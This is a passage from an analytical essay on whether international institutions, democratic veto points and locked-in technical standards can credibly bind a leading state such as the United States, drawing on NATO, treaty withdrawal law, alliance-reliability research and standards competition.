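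If Trachtenberg is right, Ikenberry's premise poorly describes what officials had in mind. Binding may still have benefited the leading state, even if its government had other reasons for it, such as keeping Western Europe from coming under Soviet control. But it is then harder to predict that a future leader will bind itself merely because it would gain. To bind for that reason, its officials would have to expect their country's decline, believe that the rules would outlast it, and care enough about a period when most of them would be out of office.

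## Whether an institution can hold a state strong enough to break it

The two-period calculation assumed that a leader would keep following the rules it accepted. But no higher authority can force a great power to comply. An institution can bind it only if breaking the rules would make it lose something it values, and the size of that loss depends on the binding device.

### What a leader would lose by ignoring the rules

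Regular consultation is the least demanding commitment. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to consult when any of them sees a threat to its security, but not to agree. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, calls such arrangements "voice opportunities", meaning chances for foreign governments to influence American decisions. A leader that skips consultation loses early warning of its allies' objections and has a weaker claim to hear about their plans.

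An integrated military command constrains a state further. Deudney and Ikenberry stress that NATO, unlike a traditional alliance, gave its members joint force planning and an international command structure, and that the members tried to make their commitment semi-permanent. A leading state that acted outside this structure could lose the use of allied bases and troops, along with war plans that depend on both. The United States would still have its own army, because the president commands American forces. West Germany assigned nearly all its combat forces to NATO and could hardly have fought a war on its own, so the integrated command bound it much more tightly than it bound the United States.

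Governments can also delegate disputes to a court or panel. In the World Trade Organization, a state that loses a case and does not change its policy faces trade retaliation from the winner, roughly equal to the harm done. A large economy can often withstand that. The International Court of Justice has even weaker means of enforcing its rulings. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States there for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbors. The United States had promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, but it tried to exclude the case three days before Nicaragua filed it. The court held it to the notice period. The United States then stopped taking part, lost the case in 1986, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and paid no damages. The main consequence for it appears to have been some embarrassment.

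Treaties with notice periods at least slow a departure. A member can leave NATO one year after notifying the US government. During that year, allies can make other arrangements and domestic opponents of leaving can organize. A leader that left without waiting would gain a few months, but other states would trust its other treaty commitments less.

Routines may be the most awkward part of an institution to give up, even though they have no legal force. Ikenberry attributes much of the "stickiness" of institutions to everyday dealings between governments and the organizations they work through. A leader that bypassed NATO would have to negotiate separately what its officials now arrange through standing committees. Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *A Flawed Framework* (2019) that because institutions are hard to create, they are also hard to re-create,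 so in the short term a state can usually keep the rules or violate them but cannot replace them. Given more time, a strong enough state may be able to revise them.

### Schweller's dilemma

Schweller argues that none of this amounts to binding. He writes that institutions cannot be "both autonomous and capable of binding strong states," in a passage that Nau quotes in the letters by Jervis and colleagues. An institution that strong states use as a tool can bind weaker members, but one that is independent of strong states lacks the power to bind them. An institution gets its money and soldiers from its members, mostly from the strongest one, so it is hard to see how it could restrain that member.

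The dilemma is persuasive about force but less so about restraint in general, because other members can withhold things the leader wants, such as bases, votes or access to their markets. An institution can help them do this together by establishing what counts as a violation and who may respond. How far it can restrain the leader then depends on how much the leader needs from the other members.

Schweller argues that America's allies did not turn against it after the Soviet Union collapsed because they trusted it. He thought the United States had little history of imperialism or greedy expansion, so the industrial democracies did not expect it to use its power against them. In his view, their institutions lasted because these countries were already at peace and shared goals and values. Ikenberry would say that the institutions helped to create the trust. NATO's survival after 1991 is consistent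 with both accounts, so it does not show which is right.

Schweller also points to occasions on which the United States disregarded its allies. Glaser repeats three of them, and they vary in what they show:

- **Suez, 1956.** President Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt to regain control of the canal. They had hidden the plan from Washington, so they had abandoned consultation first. The United States then blocked Britain's access to IMF money until Britain agreed to withdraw, which is a clear case of a strong state using an institution as a tool.
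- **Flexible response.** The Kennedy administration wanted to meet a Soviet attack with conventional forces before resorting to nuclear weapons. Allied governments objected, and NATO did not formally adopt the strategy until 1967. Consultation seems to have cost Washington several years, though it could change its own war plans in the meantime.
- **China, 1971.** President Nixon announced that he would visit China without consulting Japan, the main American ally in the region. Japan stayed in the alliance but established relations with Beijing in 1972, more than six years before the United States did.

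In each case Washington got most of what it wanted and could easily bear the consequences. But Glaser notes that these examples don't address Ikenberry's central argument, which is about weaker states protecting themselves from the leader's power. In the examples, Washington overruled allies on strategy, which is very different from attacking them.

### When the stakes are high

Glaser accepts that breaking an agreement can harm the state that breaks it. Other states may be less willing to cooperate afterwards, and a leader that weakens a norm makes it easier for others to violate it too. But he objects that this harm does not grow with the stakes. In a major war or a crippling trade war, the gain from breaking the rules may be far larger than any damage to the leader's reputation. The gain is also immediate, while the damage comes later, and governments usually give the future less weight.

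Suppose breaking a rule would lose the leader 10 units of benefit in the next period, and the leader values that period nine-tenths as much as the present. The leader will keep the rule if breaking it would gain less than 9 units now, and break it if the gain would be larger. An institution can therefore prevent many small violations and still fail to prevent the large one that a weak ally fears most. Glaser concludes that binding fails where weaker states most need it.

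As evidence, he points out that Western Europe did not use binding to solve its German problem. The British and French governments thought that West Germany, once it had recovered and rearmed, would be too strong for a purely European institution to hold, which is one reason they wanted the Americans to stay. This is good evidence of how much officials trusted binding when their own security was at risk. But France later pooled its coal and steel industries with Germany's, which suggests that it saw some value in binding once American troops were there as well.

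Glaser thinks ordinary alliance theory explains why the Europeans had reason to join NATO even if binding could not protect them from the United States. In *balance-of-threat* theory, states ally against whichever state most threatens them, judging by its power, its intentions and its ability to attack. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union but much farther away, and West European governments thought its intentions far better. States also accept more risk from their allies when the outside threat is greater, so these governments could let American troops onto their soil. Bargaining theory explains the lopsided terms, since the United States needed the alliance less than the Europeans did.

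Glaser finds little legitimacy or sense of duty in the alliance either. American officials complained for decades that their allies spent too little on defense, and sometimes threatened to withdraw forces to get their way. He does give institutions some credit. National contributions to NATO's forces changed less than one would expect from differences in power, which other scholars attribute to norms of consultation and to members treating existing shares as the natural starting point. NATO's joint planning and monitoring also let its members give West Germany more influence in the 1950s and 1960s while guarding against its growing strength, but West Germany was never the alliance's leader.

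NATO's later history is harder for alliance theory to explain. Keohane and Martin (1995) point out that John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, had forecast five years earlier that the alliance might disintegrate without a Soviet threat. By the time they wrote, it was taking steps to expand. Glaser concedes that its survival may require an institutional explanation, at least in part. But an alliance can survive without restraining its strongest member, and a leader might be more willing to keep an alliance that doesn't restrain it.

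### Influence before the moment of decision

Replying to Schweller in the letters by Jervis and colleagues, Jervis grants that an institution will not stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he argues that by then the institution may already have affected what they want and what they are able to do. Officials get used to working through it, and interest groups and parts of the bureaucracy come to depend on it. Over a longer period, people may change their ideas of what is desirable or feasible. An alliance that could not stop a war in a crisis might still prevent the crisis by keeping relations good.

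His most concrete mechanism is that an institution may influence which tools leaders build, and they can later use only the tools they have. He borrows an example from Jeffrey Legro's work on chemical weapons. The armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States disliked these weapons and neglected them between the wars, so the weapons were less attractive to political leaders when the Second World War came.

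Jervis applies this to Germany's decision not to acquire nuclear weapons. NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, in which members discussed nuclear policy, met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Because Germany did not acquire a bomb, a German leader in a later crisis would have none to consider using. Jervis admits that this was essentially an American policy, but doubts it would have worked without NATO.

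American pressure also played a part. Glaser cites research on how the United States thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions, one of several cases in which Washington used its power advantage over allies. The two explanations are more compatible than the scholarly disagreement suggests. American troops in West Germany reassured its government, and because it relied on them, Washington could also threaten to withdraw them. But this is again a case of the leader and its institutions restraining a weaker ally, while the United States kept a very large nuclear arsenal of its own. Showing that the capability mechanism binds leaders would require a case in which the leader went without a weapon or some other instrument because of an institution and later missed it.

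Jervis writes that power and insularity let the United States resist much of the socialization that institutions bring about, which is partly why he finds Schweller "more convincing than Ikenberry." He also concedes that his argument risks confusing the influence of institutions with the influence of history in general. In one of his examples, Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologue, argued in 1981 against sending troops into Poland because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace. Past conduct may well have restrained Soviet leaders in this case, but it is unclear whether any institution did.

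### Shared democracy as the real cause

In his letter, Nau suggests that Ikenberry and Schweller have both overlooked the cause they rely on. Ikenberry's two predictors, the power gap and democracy, come before the institutions. Schweller, who believes that great powers tend to expand when they can, has to explain allied trust by America's benign intentions. Nau thinks both are describing a shared political identity. Democracies have similar standards for when a government may legitimately use force, at home or abroad, so they fear each other's strength less.

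Nau supports this by separating how many institutions an order has from how much it restrains power. The Warsaw Pact countries had extensive institutions, but these did not make Soviet control consensual. The Group of Seven, a club of large industrial democracies, has less formal machinery than the United Nations, but its members do not feel threatened by American military superiority. If he is right, a leader cannot gain trust just by founding organizations, and binding is easiest among the states that need it least.

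Schweller replies that nobody has explained how to determine a country's identity or how it affects policy. The United States has been a democracy whether it was isolationist or not, and whether it favored protectionism or free trade. It has also supported dictatorships against democratic alternatives. These examples show that democracy does not determine a country's overall policy. They are weaker evidence against Nau's narrower claim about how democracies regard each other's military power, and Schweller comes close to accepting that claim when discussing trust between allies.

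### What a test would look for

Schweller complains that Jervis's argument is very difficult to disprove, because if states break the rules, Jervis can always say they would have broken them more often without institutions. Schweller proposes a test that tracks departures from the rules as the leader declines. The two sides at least predict different results for this test, and it can be extended to the other explanations.

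| If compliance rests mainly on | Departures from the rules as the leader declines |
|---|---|
| Habits, constituencies and changed preferences | Become less frequent |
| The leader's power to enforce | Become more frequent |
| Shared democratic standards | Follow changes in members' politics, not the leader's decline |
| The cost of breaking the rules | Increase where the gains from breaking them outgrow that cost |

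A simple count of violations could mislead, because one invasion matters more than fifty illegal tariffs, and stricter rules produce more recorded violations even if governments behave no worse. It also matters who departs from the rules. Gilpin expects rising challengers to overturn them, while a declining leader might abandon them because they no longer benefit it. American conduct after 1991 and American exits from regimes the United States had designed are relevant to the test, but a researcher would have to set the dates of decline before counting.

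### Binding as a moderate cost

Ikenberry wrote in 2005 that the postwar security order would leave American power "caged in institutions." The same article also makes the weaker claim that this power became "more predictable and malleable", and acknowledges that the lack of a rival had made it easier for the United States to act on its own. The evidence from Suez, Nicaragua and Japan supports the weaker claim, since it shows that a leader can break the rules but suffers some loss for doing so.

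Even a moderate cost of breaking the rules can matter, as the invented numbers from the two-period calculation show. Under the rules, the leader receives 0.6 in the later period. Suppose that breaking them would cost any state 0.15. A leader whose share without rules is still 0.7 would gain only 0.05 after enforcement costs, which is less than 0.15, so it keeps the rules. If its share has grown to 0.9, it would gain 0.25, so it breaks them. The leader gains from breaking the rules only if its share is above 0.8.

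If the leader's share has fallen to 0.5, the weaker states, not the leader, have a reason to leave. They receive 0.4 under the rules and could get 0.5 without them. That gain of 0.1 is less than the exit cost, so they stay, and the declining leader keeps the protection it hoped for.

An exit cost of this size is therefore enough to make a promise believable from the leader Ikenberry had in mind, which expects to decline, but not from one that is growing fast. Weaker states that foresee the growth will offer little for such a leader's promise unless it can raise its exit cost substantially or give them another reason to think it will not want to break the rules.

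## How democratic transparency and veto points make restraint believable

A leading state's own voters, legislature or courts may be able to punish it for breaking its word, even when no foreign state can. Ikenberry relies on this when he argues that democracies can bind themselves more credibly than autocracies. In his account, both the new institutions and the openness of American politics reassured the allies after 1945.

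His argument combines several mechanisms. Outsiders can watch a democracy make its decisions, allies can lobby inside it, and a legislature or court can block a reversal of policy. A state can have one of these without the others. A British government with a secure majority, for example, debates its policies in public but can reverse nearly any of them.

### Watching the decision

In December 1950 President Truman announced that he would send more troops to Europe, and the Senate spent the next three months debating whether he could do so without its consent. In April 1951 it approved four divisions by 69 votes to 21 and asked him to come back to Congress before sending any more. European governments could follow this in the newspapers. They learned who opposed the deployment and how many votes the opponents had, which they could not have learned from the State Department's private assurances.

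Deudney and Ikenberry go further, claiming that American decision-making is so transparent that secondary powers "are not subject to surprises." This is too strong, since Nixon's 1971 announcement about China surprised Japan. A president can plan a diplomatic opening with a few aides but needs Congress to pay for an army abroad. Allies also see little of secret programs, which may include some AI development.

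Openness also lets allies see when a promise has weak support. In May 1971, the US Senate voted 61 to 36 against halving the American force in Europe, but European defense ministers must have noticed that 36 senators supported the cut. Transparency makes a promise easier to judge, which helps a leader only if the promise has solid support at home.

### Lobbying inside the system

The American system is also unusually easy for foreigners to influence. Many offices share power, so an ally that fails with one can try another. Realists have criticized the United States for lacking a strong central authority in foreign policy. Deudney and Ikenberry reply that this lack let allies take part in American decisions and made American dominance more acceptable to them. Their example is Japanese companies, which gained considerable influence in Washington, especially over trade. Americans had no comparable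 access in Tokyo, and Deudney and Ikenberry think this imbalance helped make up for Japan's weaker position in the alliance. They also suspect that other states would have resisted Japanese dominance more than American dominance, because Japan's policy process was harder for outsiders to enter.

Toshiba's experience shows how much such access could help a foreign company. In 1987 Americans learned that one of its subsidiaries had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The Senate voted to ban imports from the whole group. Toshiba hired lobbyists, and many American companies that bought its parts complained to Congress. The 1988 trade act banned imports only from the subsidiary, though it barred the parent from government contracts for three years.

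But Toshiba could afford lobbyists, and its customers had their own reasons to help. A poor country with little American investment has neither advantage. An ally's companies may also want different things than its government does. Lobbying can soften a particular decision, but it doesn't give an ally the power to stop one.

### Blocking a reversal

A *veto point* is a body, such as a legislature or court, whose consent is needed to change policy. The political scientist George Tsebelis explains in *Veto Players* (2002) why more veto points make policy harder to change. Each agrees only to changes it prefers to the current policy, so adding another can reduce the number of changes they all accept but can never increase it.

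Suppose American support for an alliance can be anywhere from 0 to 10 and now stands at 5. The president wants 2 and the Senate wants 7, and each prefers policies closer to its own position. The president will accept only a cut and the Senate only an increase, so support stays at 5. The same would be true of any other starting level between 2 and 7. Adding a House of Representatives that wants 4 makes no difference, because its position lies between the other two. A House that wants 9 would lock in any level from 2 to 9. The distance between the veto points' positions therefore matters more than the number of veto points.

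Congress used its veto this way in 2017, when many members feared that President Trump would lift sanctions on Russia. It voted 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House for a law requiring him to submit any such step for congressional review. The law made American policy toward Russia harder to reverse, but the German and Austrian governments had objected to the Senate's bill because it threatened European companies involved in a Russian gas pipeline. Congress can stop a president from changing a policy, but that policy may not be the one allies prefer.

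### Whether democracies break fewer promises

If these mechanisms work, democracies should keep more of their promises. Military alliances provide some of the best evidence, because the treaties set out what each member must do and wars show whether it does.

Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) compares what alliance treaties required with what members did in wars between 1816 and 1944, and finds that states fulfilled their commitments about 75 percent of the time. Democracies were less likely than other states to violate their commitments. Major powers were more likely to do so, as were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The last two findings are awkward for binding theory, because a leading state is almost always a major power and Ikenberry's theory requires its promises to last through a large change in its power.

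In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined whether states ended bilateral alliances early between 1919 and 2001 after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader. Such a change made early termination more likely in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies. This result probably supports Ikenberry's argument the most, since frequent elections would otherwise seem to make a democracy a poor partner for a long agreement.

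In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) accept that democracies have more durable alliances, but deny that this makes democracies more reliable when an ally is at war. They argue that majorities shift, and that the people who wanted the alliance may not be the ones who would have to fight for it. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene in their allies' wars.

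The two sides partly disagree about what reliability means. Leeds would count a state that promised only to consult, and did so, as reliable even if it sent no troops, while someone counting only which allies fought would not. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found in *Careful Commitments* that democracies tend to make more limited alliance promises, and they argue that democratic leaders do so because they expect serious consequences if they break them. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty fits this pattern because it lets each member choose its response. A weak ally may find a democracy's promise more believable partly because the democracy has promised less.

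Other work questions whether democracies make more reliable allies. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, used a statistical model that also accounts for how states developed, and found democracies no more reliable than other regimes. Alliances formed during conflict were especially unreliable. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, argue that reliability depends on the geopolitical setting and on members' opportunities to break their promises. They point out that Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent after Russia invaded Ukraine, although President Biden had promised to defend every inch of NATO territory. But a frontline country might well rearm even if it fully trusted its ally, so this example is weaker evidence than their statistical work.

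The case that democracies are reliable partners is therefore stronger for keeping the terms of a treaty than for defending an ally. Neither result transfers easily to a state far stronger than all its partners, because there have been few such states to study.

### When the Senate says no

Veto points can also keep a leader from making a promise. Under the US Constitution, a president can make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree.

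The Senate voted on the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, first with reservations associated with Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of its foreign relations committee. One reservation denied any obligation to defend other members of the League of Nations unless Congress approved in each case. Wilson told Democrats to reject this version, and it failed by 39 votes to 55. The treaty without reservations then failed by 38 to 53. In March 1920, 21 Democrats defied Wilson and voted for a version with reservations, which won 49 votes to 35 but fell seven votes short of the required two thirds.

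Ikenberry puts much of the blame for this failure on Wilson's stubbornness, but the Senate's two-thirds rule also contributed. That rule might have made an American promise credible, yet it helped prevent the United States from making one. Under a simple majority rule, the treaty would have passed in March 1920, although Wilson could still have refused to complete the ratification.

The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, had already given up his demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for a related promise from the United States and Britain to defend France against a German attack. The Senate never voted on the American guarantee, and the British one would take effect only if the American one did, so France got neither.

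The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Only four Republicans voted for it, although the leaders of Britain, France and Germany had published a joint appeal for ratification in the *New York Times* five days earlier. The treaty cannot enter into force without American ratification. The United States still kept to the testing moratorium it had begun in 1992 for at least another quarter of a century, which gave other states much of the restraint they wanted without the commitment.

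### Leaving by the president's decision

The U.S. Constitution has no rule for leaving a treaty. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defense treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with China. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a *political question*, meaning one for the president and Congress to settle without the courts. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. Presidents have since left treaties on their own authority.

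A state that wants others to trust its promises would make its commitments easy to enter and hard to leave. The United States does the opposite. If all senators vote, it needs 67 of them to join a treaty but only the president to leave it. In the earlier example, a president who wants 2 and can act alone moves American support from 5 to 2. Presidents can also bypass the Senate by making executive agreements, but the next president can usually drop those just as easily.

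Congress tried to change this for NATO in December 2023. Section 1250A of that year's defense authorization act forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars spending on a withdrawal, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is the first and only statute to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty. Its lead sponsors were Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican. Rubio later became Trump's secretary of state, and in the spring of 2026 he said Washington would have to reexamine its relations with NATO after the war with Iran.

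At about the same time, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), he was angry that the allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Many observers expected him to announce a withdrawal in a televised address that evening, but he did not.

It is uncertain whether the statute would stop him. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the president alone has the power to withdraw from treaties. A challenger would also have to persuade a court to hear the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* identifies two obstacles, the political question doctrine and *standing*, the requirement that whoever sues has suffered an injury a court can remedy. The statute helps with the first, since Congress has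 now taken the formal position that Powell found missing in 1979. The Supreme Court also held in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) that courts may decide disputes over constitutional powers even when they concern foreign affairs. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, finds a substantial possibility that a court would now rule on the merits. But Brookings' *Envisioning the legal fight over NATO withdrawal* (2026) explains that nobody has yet asked a court to enforce such a law.

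Some members of Congress want a stronger law. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*, describes a bipartisan proposal from September 2026 that would make the president consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal from NATO. Any action to withdraw would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. But a ban on leaving cannot make a president defend an ally. A president could stay in NATO, bring troops home and answer an attack on Estonia with a diplomatic protest, so continued US membership would do little to reassure allies worried about abandonment.

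### The tariff ruling

Courts can restrain a president when someone has a clear right to sue and the law clearly gives the disputed power to Congress. In February 2025, Trump used a 1977 law on economic emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner. No earlier president had used the act for tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act did not authorize them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the majority reasoned that the act lets presidents "regulate" imports, but the ordinary meaning of that word does not include taxing them, and the Constitution gives the power to impose tariffs to Congress.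 Two Trump appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined the majority.

The Supreme Court's ruling removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs, according to the law firm memo *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by Paul, Weiss. But the protection came late for America's trading partners. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but left them in force during the appeals, and in the meantime Japan and the European Union had accepted new trade terms under pressure from them. The Court was also interpreting an American statute, not a promise to other countries, so Congress could authorize the same tariffs again. Presidents can also still use other laws to tax particular imports, such as steel and cars.

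The ruling is therefore a limited guide to how courts would treat a withdrawal from NATO. Importers that had paid the tariffs could easily show an injury, and the Constitution explicitly gives Congress power over tariffs. Someone challenging a NATO withdrawal would have neither advantage.

### Polarization and the next president

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2017 that polarization makes it harder for presidents to win bipartisan support for treaties and other ambitious commitments. He also expected larger swings in foreign policy whenever the presidency changed hands.

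Tsebelis's reasoning explains why these two effects go together. If one party wants alliance support of 4 and the other wants 6, a president who can act alone will move it by only 2 points after a change of party. If they want 1 and 9, the swing is 8 points. But where the parties must agree, the same distance makes existing policy harder to change. Polarization should therefore strengthen commitments that Congress has written into law and weaken those that a president can end alone. A president can end most treaties alone, and a polarized Senate is unlikely to give a new one the two-thirds vote it needs. Allies then have good reason to discount an American promise that extends beyond the next election, or to ask for something they can use before then.

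In a survey experiment in Britain by Rachel Myrick, another political scientist, reading about polarization in American politics made respondents view the United States less favorably as a long-term partner. Governments may react differently from these members of the public, since officials already follow American politics and have fewer alternatives to the alliance than a survey respondent might imagine.

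Polarization also makes it risky to rely on the finding by Leeds and colleagues that changes of government do not lead democracies to end alliances early. Their data stop in 2001, and for most of the Cold War the leaders of both American parties supported the main alliances. A new president from the other party usually had different supporters but much the same view of NATO, so their American cases are weak evidence of what happens when the parties disagree about the alliance.

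## How early technical standards become hard to change

A new president can drop many of a predecessor's promises but could not easily change the width of American railway tracks, because the country's locomotives and freight cars would no longer fit them. The width stays the same without any treaty or court enforcing it. If a leading state could write rules that lasted in the same way, other states would have much less reason to worry about its next election.

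### How an early lead grows

A technical standard is a shared specification, such as the distance between two rails or the format in which computers exchange messages. Many standards have *increasing returns*, meaning each adopter makes the standard more valuable to the next. Which standard prevails can then depend on the order of past events as well as on present costs and preferences, an effect called *path dependence*.

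The economist Brian Arthur modeled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them value a technology more as more people adopt it. In a numerical example from the economic historian Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a buyer's favorite starts out worth 10 and the other technology 8, and every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

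Neither technology is better overall in that example. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds an example in which the market settles on the weaker option. In this example, all buyers have the same preferences, and B improves faster than A as people adopt it.

| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
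| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 4. That choice makes A slightly more valuable to the second buyer and leaves B at 4, so everyone who follows also chooses A. After 90 adoptions, the next buyer gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if the earlier buyers had chosen B.

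With the same numbers, a sponsor of B would spend far less by acting first. To make B win from the start, the sponsor would have to pay the first buyer 6 to choose it, each later buyer slightly less, and nobody after the twentieth, for a total of 63. If the sponsor waited until A had 100 adopters, the total would be about 435. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing after lock-in, while a subsidy large enough to work would drive out the winner.

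### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of path dependence. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, which led new typists to learn the same layout. According to David, this cycle later kept out a better layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s.

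In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Dvorak had supervised a US Navy study often cited in favor of his layout. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the Dvorak layout's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent, although Puffert reports an estimate of about 10 percent from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics. Puffert also notes that the two economists never answered David's argument about typing schools. QWERTY may well have become the standard by historical accident, then, without doing typists much harm.

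Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly, in *Path Dependence* (1998), that Arthur's buyers cannot see ahead or make deals. If someone owned B, the owner could spend the 63 on early buyers and recover it from later ones, who would gain far more than that. They accept that old choices persist and that people sometimes regret choices whose results they could not foresee, but they doubt that a market will stay with an inferior standard when someone could profit by organizing a switch.

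Britain's small coal wagons are a difficult case for Liebowitz and Margolis. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on another historian, Van Vleck, who considered small wagons efficient because they suited small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalized the mines and railways after the Second World War and could replace all the wagons.

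Lock-in is therefore real when users have to match each other and nobody can organize or pay for a joint switch. Spain still has a different railway gauge from France because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. The locked-in standard need not be a bad one, because a leading state that wants to keep an advantage only needs its standard to last and to suit its own companies. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis have no category for this contest between winners and losers. Liebowitz and Margolis are also less confident about choices made outside markets, where those who would gain from a change may be unable to write enforceable contracts to compensate those who would lose. States are in much the same position, so lock-in may be more common between governments than between companies.

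### Power and organization

Suppose two states use different standards for the same equipment and gain 2 each. If both adopt the leader's standard, the leader gains 10 and the other state 7. If both adopt the other state's standard, the leader gains 7 and the other state 10. Both prefer a common standard to separate ones, but each would rather it be its own. Once they share a standard, neither will switch alone, because its gain would fall to 2.

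Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that disputes over international communications were mostly about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no state can gain without another losing. Relative power decided the result. Governments formed no regime for radio broadcasting or for satellite observation of other countries, because power was very unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. But even strong states had to negotiate over radio frequencies, because their signals suffer if others transmit on the same frequency. Krasner also found, however, that the rules changed as national power changed, which is closer to Gilpin's view than to Ikenberry's.

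Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, added a second influence, how each country organizes its own standard-setting. They studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies that together produce about 80 percent of international product standards. European countries usually have a single national standards organization, with a structure much like ISO's. The United States has several hundred, which compete with each other and share information mainly with their members. A company that wants to influence an international standard has to hear about it early and needs its national delegation to present a single position, and the European system happens to be better at both.

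*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports on a survey from 2001 and 2002 that received 1,385 responses from companies in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. 83 percent of the European companies typically knew about a new standard by the last stage at which they could still influence it, compared with just under 70 percent of the American ones. First drafts also differed from existing practice less often for the European companies. After adjusting for exports, company size and other factors, a European company was 11.5 percentage points less likely than an American one to be rarely or never involved. 93 percent of the European companies agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, but only 52 percent of the American ones did.

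Büthe and Mattli argue that power cannot explain these differences, because the United States and Europe had about equal economic power. They also found that companies seldom asked their governments to intervene. But ISO gives each country one vote in the final stages of approving a standard, so Europe has many votes to America's one, however well information travels. Comparing two equal powers also cannot show how much power matters when it is unequal. The survey does not refute Krasner, but it is good evidence that a strong state can lose influence through poor organization, which his argument leaves out.

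### Negotiation, market size and compulsion

Europe gained its strongest position in mobile phones through negotiation. In 1987 operators from thirteen European countries agreed to introduce a common digital system, GSM, and European regulators then required companies with the relevant licenses to use it. American regulators let companies choose, and at one point the United States had four competing systems with almost nationwide coverage. GSM became the most widely used system in the world, partly because customers could roam between countries and mass production made phones cheaper. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, meanwhile lost authority over standards, first to a European institute and later to industry groups formed around each technology.

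However, the benefits of GSM did not stay in Europe. The American company Motorola held many of the essential patents, and China's Huawei, which sold GSM equipment, became the largest supplier of mobile networks. The standard outlasted the advantage Europe had gained by writing it. Each new generation of mobile technology also reopened the competition.

Companies from all the main markets negotiated the 5G standard in a joint body called 3GPP. In 2016 they settled a dispute over error-correcting codes by using a method favored by Qualcomm, an American chip designer, for data and one favored by Huawei for control signals. When the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from standards meetings because they feared that sharing technical information there would break the law. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let them take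 part. Washington was campaigning against Huawei at the time, but it evidently decided that it would be more harmful for American companies to miss the meetings than to take part alongside Huawei.

A large market can spread its rules without negotiation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*. Companies that must follow European Union rules to sell in Europe often follow them everywhere, because making a single version of a product is cheaper. In 2023, Apple put the USB-C port required by a European law on its new iPhones worldwide. But when another European law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it allowed them only in the EU, since software is easier to vary by country. The effect is strongest where separate versions are expensive, so it may be weaker for the many AI services that are cheap to vary or withhold.

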